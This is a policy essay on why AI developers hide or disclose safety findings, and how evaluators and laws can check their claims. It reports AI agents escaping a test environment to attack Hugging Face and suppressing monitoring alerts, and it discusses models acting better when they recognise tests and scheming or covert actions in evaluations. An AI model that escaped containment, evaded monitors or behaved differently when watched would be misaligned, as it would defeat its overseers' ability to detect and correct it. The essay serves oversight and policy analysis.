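A safety finding can become evidence that a company knew about a danger and carried on. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He alleges that the company misled consumers about how safely it tests its models and created a public nuisance, but no court has ruled on these claims.

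California's suit against OpenAI gives developers some reason to regret being open. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. He also cites its published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at a competitor could reasonably advise against publishing similar research.

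But Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for what it did not disclose. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office served a subpoena in September and says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, which describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other thin material. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

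Staying silent may not keep a developer's records private either. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that. Discovery is also slow, and rivals would have built several more models before it produced a useful record.

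The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a company can lower its risk of facing a similar claim by promising less. Saying less wouldn't protect it from a nuisance claim, which depends on the danger itself. Together, the two legal claims should make developers more careful about broad assurances of safety, but they might also discourage the specific promises that rivals would find most useful.

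On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected one way of easing this fear. He told a House committee that the government should not give AI developers "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In his view, the best guarantee of safety is making developers liable for what they build. The request he described was broader than Amodei's, although OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI.

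Bessent is right that immunity would weaken a company's reason to prevent harm. But a government could protect the act of reporting without excusing the incident. American pilots, for example, can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use these reports to punish them. Under a similar rule for AI, the victim of an attack could still sue and prove the case with other evidence, and the developer would have less reason to avoid putting its own investigation in writing.

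### Embarrassment, leads and lags

Companies also hide poor results to avoid looking bad. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. A company may have an innocent reason for a short delay, such as warning the victims or repairing the fault, but waiting until outsiders find out is harder to explain. OpenAI has since published a framework that favours disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", so outsiders can now hold the company to that standard.

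A leader may also stay silent because it calculates that disclosure would help its rival. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that must solve one research problem before starting on a second. The first problem might be impossible, and neither firm can see whether the other has solved it. A firm that discloses a solution wins the first reward, or half of it if its rival has also succeeded, but disclosure lets the rival begin the second problem.

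In equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success, conceals a later one, and quits if it has found nothing by a certain point. Suppose the rewards are 40 and 60, and there is a 20% chance that the rival has secretly solved the first problem. A firm that has just solved it expects 66 from disclosing and 90 from staying silent, because a rival that hasn't solved it is about to quit and leave the firm both rewards. Earlier in the race, the rival has much longer to find the solution and claim half the first reward, so the firm prefers to secure that reward at once by disclosing.

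An AI company with a breakthrough might likewise be happy for competitors to think its approach is a dead end. This could even slow the race if they gave up. But the model probably exaggerates how much an AI developer would lose by disclosing. Firms in the model can disclose only by handing over the solution, whereas an AI developer can publish a test score and keep the method secret. Song and Zhao also describe a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues that predicts the opposite timing. In that model, a solution becomes more valuable as its owner waits, so firms conceal it early and disclose it once it has matured.

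A developer that is far behind has other reasons to hide its position. If it admits the gap, investors and researchers may leave, and rivals may see no reason to offer anything in return for its restraint. There is little direct evidence of this motive, since a company hiding its weakness won't say so. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking trillion-dollar valuations, which gives any company in their position a reason to look strong. The best reply to these worries is that a bluff can frighten rivals into going faster, as Khrushchev's missile boasts did, while an evaluator could reassure rivals without revealing how far behind the company is.

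| Reason for refusal | Where the public may benefit from secrecy | What this does not justify hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A stolen method could help a trailing rival catch up and intensify the race | Which safety tests the company ran, and whether the model passed |
| Security of models | Attackers could use a detailed account of a flaw | That a serious flaw exists |
| Antitrust exposure | Rivals could use private talks to fix prices or divide customers | Safety results that a company publishes to everyone |
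| Legal liability | Staff may investigate more candidly if their reports can't become evidence | The incident and the harm it caused |
| Embarrassment | None | Poor results |
| A leader's lead | In a close and hostile race, news of the gap may lead both sides to skip precautions | The lead, from an evaluator who will not pass it on |
| A laggard's lag | The same, if the gap is small | That its models are below an agreed danger level |

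### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies with something to hide can't benefit from silence. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own score, and customers pay more for a system they think is safer. If customers assume that a silent company is average, they treat it as a 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then score between 0 and 50, so customers should treat each as a 25. Every company above 25 now gains by publishing, and customers should then treat those still silent as a 12.5. This process, called unravelling, continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

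If this worked perfectly, nobody would need a disclosure law. It fails in AI partly because disclosure can harm the company that discloses. Suppose that publishing its score harms a company as much as losing 10 points would, through legal risk or lost secrets. Unravelling then stops at 20. A company with a score of 20 does equally well either way, because publishing leaves it with the equivalent of 10, and customers treat silent companies as 10s, which is now their average. If the loss is 30 points, every company below 60 stays silent, and if it is 50, none of them publishes.

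It also fails when outsiders can't check the evidence. If any company can claim a score of 100, customers should ignore every claim and treat each company as a 50. Even a genuine score can mislead if the company chose which one to publish. If a company runs three unrelated tests, each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 100, and publishes only the best result, the published score will average 75.

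Outsiders may not know whether a company ran the test. A company with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran it. If untested companies average 50 and can't prove that they are untested, unravelling stops at the following scores.

| Share of companies that ran the test | Tested companies that stay silent |
|---|---|
| 50% | Those below about 41 |
| 90% | Those below about 24 |
| 99% | Those below about 9 |
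| 100% | Only those at 0 |

Fear of liability makes this worse, because a company that never runs a test has no bad result for a court to find. A law could restore much of the pressure by requiring developers to state which tests they ran and on which version of the model, even if they did not have to publish the scores.

Unravelling is less reliable for capability than for safety. The argument assumes that every company wants outsiders to think its score is high. But a company that keeps quiet about its capability might be ahead and want to surprise its rivals, or behind and want to keep its investors, and rivals can't tell which.

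### When disclosure is itself a dilemma

Safety disclosures often benefit companies that didn't make them. If one developer explains how its agents escaped, its competitors can fix the same weakness, but only the first developer faces the headlines and lawsuits. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to disclose, and each disclosure gives both companies a benefit of 3 and the discloser a loss of 4. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first.

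| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma because each company gains 1 by staying silent, whatever the other does. Two companies could therefore be in a trust dilemma over whether to race, but in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to disclose the information that would end the race.

OpenAI's response to the California suit fits this pattern. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified. This claim serves OpenAI's interests, and the state had other grounds for choosing it. OpenAI said it had found no other incident of its own as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Still, a competitor that had kept its incidents quiet would have had less to fear that week.

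The remedies change different parts of the table. The illustrative figures below show how much A gains by disclosing instead of staying silent.

| Remedy | Change to the example | A's gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −1 |
| Simultaneous exchange | Neither disclosure goes out unless both do | 2 if B also agrees, otherwise 0 |
| Trusted intermediary | The cost falls to 1 and the benefit to 2 | 1 |
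| Limited redaction | The cost falls to 2 and the benefit to 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A duty on both companies | Either one pays a penalty of 2 for silence | 1 |

### Exchanges, intermediaries and redaction

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a simultaneous exchange in August 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they released the results on the same day. Both relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic reported "concerning behavior" in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well on tests of jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training).

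The exchange showed that competitors could publish unflattering findings about each other without either withdrawing. But it did not require much trust, because the models were already public and neither company had to open its training records. By the time the results came out, both companies had also released newer models that they said were improvements. An exchange about unreleased systems would be much more useful to rivals trying to agree on a pace, but each company would have to worry that the other was holding back its best model.

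Outside evaluators can inspect information that a developer wants to keep from rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can examine source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's willingness to grant this access suggests that the fear of imitation can be overcome, at least for a company under political pressure.

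Evaluators depend on the companies they assess, which weakens this remedy. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with potential conflicts of interest. Reuters reported that when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, although they stood by its findings. If a law guaranteed evaluators access, they wouldn't have to worry that candour would lose them future invitations.

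Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may decide it is safer to say little, so an agreement with an evaluator should specify what staff may discuss.

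Redaction is the easiest remedy to adopt. OpenAI already removes confidential material from evaluators' reports and lets the evaluators say whether it made major cuts. Redaction works only if the sensitive material can be separated from the useful material. If the redactions in the example cut the benefit of each disclosure to 1 and left the harm at 2, A would again lose 1 by disclosing. An evaluator that has read the full version can reduce this problem by saying whether the missing passages would change its conclusions.

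### Duties that bind every competitor

A legal duty to disclose can end the dilemma because no company has to go first. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes the main requirements of California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. Certain developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing risk, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

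Rivals can read the public documents. For large developers, these include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and whether third-party evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This makes it harder for a company that has run tests to pass as one that hasn't. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

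Rivals don't see the incident reports. Developers must normally file these within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, 2025). The attorney general or the emergency office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). This exemption should make companies more willing to report, but it leaves their competitors as uncertain as before.

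New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on confidential disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give some of it to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office must protect trade secrets, so rivals learn little from these filings unless the provider publishes them.

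OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check its internal controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The internal team and the auditor both report to that committee. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord specifies no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

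| Measure | Who receives the main safety information | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and some risk assessments | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents | Frameworks and the office's annual report |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and other authorities; some technical information for companies that build on the models | A summary of training data |
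| White House Accord | A committee of the company's own board | Whatever the company chooses to share |

The accord is therefore least useful to a company that doubts its competitors. A company could comply fully while its rivals learned nothing about its audit results. Even if every signatory published its audit, the findings would be hard to compare because the companies would have used different tests. The accord could still improve safety inside each company, and the regular meetings might produce the common tests it lacks.

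The binding laws have limits too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what a company might gain by hiding a serious problem before going public. In the payoff example, a penalty changes a developer's choice only if it exceeds 1, the gain from silence. A developer can also comply by publishing a vague framework or a heavily redacted report. None of these laws binds a foreign developer that stays out of the markets they cover, so they can do little about a race between states. In such a race, inspection also raises a harder conflict between proof and military secrecy.

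A regulator that already receives confidential reports could help rivals without revealing anyone's secrets by requiring a common test, receiving the full results and publishing only whether each developer passed. Companies would still worry about what the regulator might leak or use against them. But they could no longer say that being open would put them alone at a disadvantage, and a developer with no published result would find its absence much harder to explain.

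## Checking a company's safety claims

Publishing that a developer passed a safety check reassures a rival only if the developer could have failed, and many safety claims are too vague for any evidence to disprove. For example, "We take the risk of rogue agents seriously" is compatible with almost anything an inspector might find. A proper check starts with a claim that could prove false and an agreement about what evidence would refute it. The developer then gives access to an outside evaluator, who tests the claim independently and publishes the finding and its limits. The developer and evaluator repeat this process when the model changes.

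### One claim in six steps

Suppose a developer uses AI agents to write code and run experiments, and claims that in November, fewer than one in 10,000 agent sessions included an attempt to get around human supervision. This claim could be tested because it specifies a period, a group of systems and a rate, but it still needs a definition of an attempt. An agent that deletes a log to free up disk space leaves much the same trace as one that does so to hide a mistake, so the developer and whoever checks the claim should agree how to classify such cases before anyone looks at the records. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. The biggest assumption here is that the developer's records include every session.

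Next, the two sides agree on which results would support or refute the claim. Suppose the evaluator will examine 30,000 randomly chosen sessions. If the true rate were exactly one attempt per 10,000 sessions, the sample would contain three attempts on average. It would contain none about 5% of the time, and seven or more about 3% of the time. The two sides could agree that finding none supports the claim, finding seven or more refutes it, and anything in between leaves it undecided. If they waited for the results before setting these thresholds, each side could interpret the results in its own favor, with the developer dismissing six attempts as bad luck or a critic treating a single attempt as a breach.

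The evaluator has to draw the sample of sessions itself, because a developer could leave out the bad ones. It also needs to talk to the engineers who run the agents, because they are the most likely to know whether some agents leave no records.

At five minutes per session, reading the sample would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The evaluator would probably have an AI system do most of the reading. It would then need to estimate how much that system missed, which it could do by planting 200 staged attempts among the real sessions without telling the developer which they were. If the AI reader found 160 of them, it would be catching about 80%, and the evaluator would need a sample of 37,500 sessions for a clean result to be equally strong evidence. Tests of the model itself also need secrecy, since a developer that knows the questions can train for them. MINT Research's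 *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff describing an arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

According to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, the most useful reports specify the claim that the evaluators designed their test to check. In an honest report on this case, the evaluator might state that it found no attempts in 37,500 recorded sessions, that its AI reader caught about 80% of staged attempts, and that it could not rule out unrecorded sessions. The evaluator should also list any access the developer refused.

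The finding applies to November's agents. For the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reasons to test again include significant model updates, new tools such as web search, longer context windows and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). AISI also watches for outside advances, such as new software for running agents, that can make an unchanged model more capable. Developers sometimes change a model just before launch, too late for outsiders to check. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that its safeguards worked.

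### What tests of a finished model leave out

Until recently, outside evaluators could not have checked the claim about agent sessions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of them tested models before release through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model from outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. That description covers the model and its safeguards, but not whether staff follow the company's rules.

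When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model and a version without its usual safeguards. It also shared the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire in writing. This was more access than evaluators usually get. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

A finished model also reveals little about how its developer trained it. Two companies could release equally well-behaved models even if one investigated every warning sign during training and the other trained away the symptoms at the end. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants outsiders to assess the training run itself, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warnings. A competitor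 deciding whether to trust the developer would probably learn more from those responses than from the model's final score.

The danger from internal use depends on what tasks the company gives its agents, what permissions they have and who watches them. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer could reproduce some of these conditions for remote evaluators, but that the evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy matched the real systems, which change constantly.

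Limited time weakens even a well-designed check. One evaluator working for three weeks could read about 1,440 of the sessions in the example. If none of them contained an attempt, the evaluator could be confident only that the rate of attempts was below about one in 480. That evidence is far too weak to support the developer's claim.

A different problem is that models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Those models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also reported that suppressing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour.

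A safety method can look better than it is if the model recognises when it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that a training method developed with Apollo reduced covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in tests of its o3 model. OpenAI warned that greater awareness of being tested might have affected the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 4%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate will fall to 1%, even though the model treats real users the same as before.

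Records of ordinary internal work are less vulnerable to this, since an agent has less reason to think it is being tested. But an evaluator usually has to be inside the company to see these records.

### From the pledges to the agreements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research worked on two projects at OpenAI. For one, they spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, but could not query the model involved. For the other, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and that OpenAI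 employees accompanied them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers couldn't tell whether the summary was complete or heavily cut.

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Altman responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support but made no commitments that their competitors could check.

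Anthropic announced its first full arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR is in the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking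 to others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, had published its terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo set out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

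| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert their own controls, and whether anyone could tell | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Staff access | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
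| Publication | METR decides, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports, with limits on what it can repeat from employees | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
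| Right to explain redactions | METR can publicly question them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions |

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, test intermediate versions of the model and examine records from training and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. The two have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet decided its scope.

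Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and it will publish some of what it learns. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a competitor should probably not count it as an independent check.

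The limits on Apollo's use of its conversations with employees may matter more than the length of its stay. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule is a reasonable protection against rumour. But if an employee said that managers had ignored a warning, OpenAI would have a motive not to confirm it, and Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions.

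### The Evaluator Forum's conditions and Apollo's principles

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) offers a standard for judging these terms. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed this open letter in September. The letter sets five conditions: independent evaluators, a range of evaluators and viewpoints, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

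OpenAI does best on the second condition, since it has admitted four organisations with different expertise. Anthropic has so far given employee-like access only to METR. The forum also wants evaluators to be independent, with editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Transluce meets this condition fairly well because it accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear. According to a report by The Information, cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Both developers also choose their own evaluators, which the forum's letter does not forbid.

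The record on openness is mixed. Evaluators at both companies can now describe the limits on their work, a clear improvement on the summer review. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to the committee. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. The forum would allow redactions only to protect specific interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and would put a time limit on the process.

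Whether Transluce is protected from retaliation is harder for outsiders to assess. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the second. A funder could help by guaranteeing Transluce's budget for several years, but it could not guarantee that OpenAI would invite Transluce back.

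Anthropic's terms for METR nearly meet the forum's condition on access, except that they ban examining model architecture. OpenAI's terms fall well short of it. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the forum's letter two months earlier. Transluce presumably decided that limited access was better than none, and it may be right, but its decision shows how little bargaining power evaluators have while companies can choose whether to grant access.

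Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. It also treats "meta-transparency", the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI agreed to this. However, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

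Apollo can take part on those terms without breaking its rule against misrepresentation, as long as it states the limits prominently. Some readers will still remember only that Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI, so Apollo should put the limits next to each conclusion instead of in an appendix.

### Is the access "employee-like"?

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, so such an employee couldn't complain to Apollo about the company without OpenAI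 finding out.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has given each assessor different terms. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the programme as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and know how such arrangements work.

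Mowshowitz makes the criticism that matters most for competitors, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A company could do well in all four and still ignore its own rules whenever it was in a hurry.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also has a process for giving assessors official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

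Although the industry has no agreed standard, OpenAI had two examples to work from. The Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier. Some laws also require outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. An annual audit would give an outsider a reason to ask for records every year, though it would not amount to embedded evaluation.

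The promise to deepen access is easier to test. The planned follow-up with Transluce would last about eight weeks and cover more models and information about how test results influence release decisions. If it goes ahead on those terms, OpenAI will have a good answer to some of its critics. The early news from Apollo's pilot is less encouraging. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

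### What a competitor can conclude

Suppose Apollo reports finding no sign that OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their controls. That should somewhat reassure a competitor that thought OpenAI was neglecting this danger, but not one that expected OpenAI to speed up during a joint pause.

Shared labels would make it easier to judge how far to trust a report. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research. Without such labels, a competitor has to work out from each report who chose the evidence and what the evaluator couldn't see.

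How much a check can reveal depends heavily on who chooses the evidence. Suppose a developer does ten large training runs in a year and breaks its own safety procedure in one of them. If the developer chooses which run the evaluator examines, it can always avoid the bad one. If the evaluator picks two runs at random and never misses a breach in a run it examines, it has a 20% chance of catching this one, slightly above the 18% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. OpenAI's decision to show METR its largest reinforcement learning run falls between these two cases. OpenAI chose the run, but outsiders would probably worry most about the largest one, and OpenAI had little room to pick a flattering example once it said the run was its largest.

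Good scores on tests that the developer designed are weak evidence that it keeps its safety commitments, because a company that ignored its commitments could also score well. Internal records showing that the developer postponed a profitable release after a failed safety test, while a competitor was about to launch, would be much stronger evidence.

A commitment with a date is even simpler for an evaluator to check. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before anyone inside the company can use a newly trained frontier model for research. An evaluator with access to computing records could confirm that no frontier pretraining run had started and that no one had used a new model for research during the 14-day wait.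 The evaluator could publish both findings without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could later check compliance with agreed limits on the pace of development in much the same way.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Quarterly reports would be too slow for checking a commitment about pace unless the evaluator could also report a breach within days. Transluce's agreement would not serve this purpose, because it doesn't let Transluce publish results about models used only inside the company.

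A competitor should also look for unfavourable findings. If an evaluator reports that a developer broke one of its own rules, and a few months later confirms that the developer has fixed the problem, the competitor learns that the developer could not or would not suppress the finding. It then has more reason to believe the evaluator's next favourable report.

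## Checking a rival state's claims without exposing its secrets

A company can show an evaluator its secrets because the evaluator doesn't compete with it. A state has more trouble finding such an outsider to check its claims. The inspectors either come from its rival or work for an international body that the rival may have infiltrated, and whatever they learn while looking for violations could also help the rival win a war.

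*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that rival states seldom agree to limit arms because of a transparency-security trade-off. Two states that arm against each other often end up with much the same balance of power as before and much less money, so both should prefer limits. But an agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, and not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the states keep arming even though both would rather stop.

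In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, complying is worth 10, undetected cheating 12 and an open race 1, so a state does better by cheating unless the chance of detection is above about 18%. Suppose each state also loses something from the secrets inspectors learn, whether it complies or cheats. It will sign only if complying is still worth more than the open race, so the loss must be less than 9.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Loss from exposed secrets | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating | Result |
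|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing missile silos from orbit | 90% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.6 | The agreement holds |
| A short tour of a military data centre | 10% | 3 | 7 | 7.9 | Cheating pays |
| A thorough search of the same data centre | 60% | 11 | −1 | −5.6 | Neither state signs |

A search that caught 20% of cheats at a loss of 5 would be just enough to save the agreement. Most technical work on AI verification aims to find such an inspection, either by catching more cheats or by exposing less.

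The losses from inspection don't cancel out when both sides inspect each other. If each learns where the other's forces are vulnerable, each has more reason to strike first in a crisis, and both are less safe. The losses may also be unequal, because a state that is ahead has more methods worth copying.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Three cases are too few to show how often the trade-off is decisive, and a government that dislikes arms limits for other reasons can always cite security instead. But Iraq is a striking example because later events revealed what it had been hiding.

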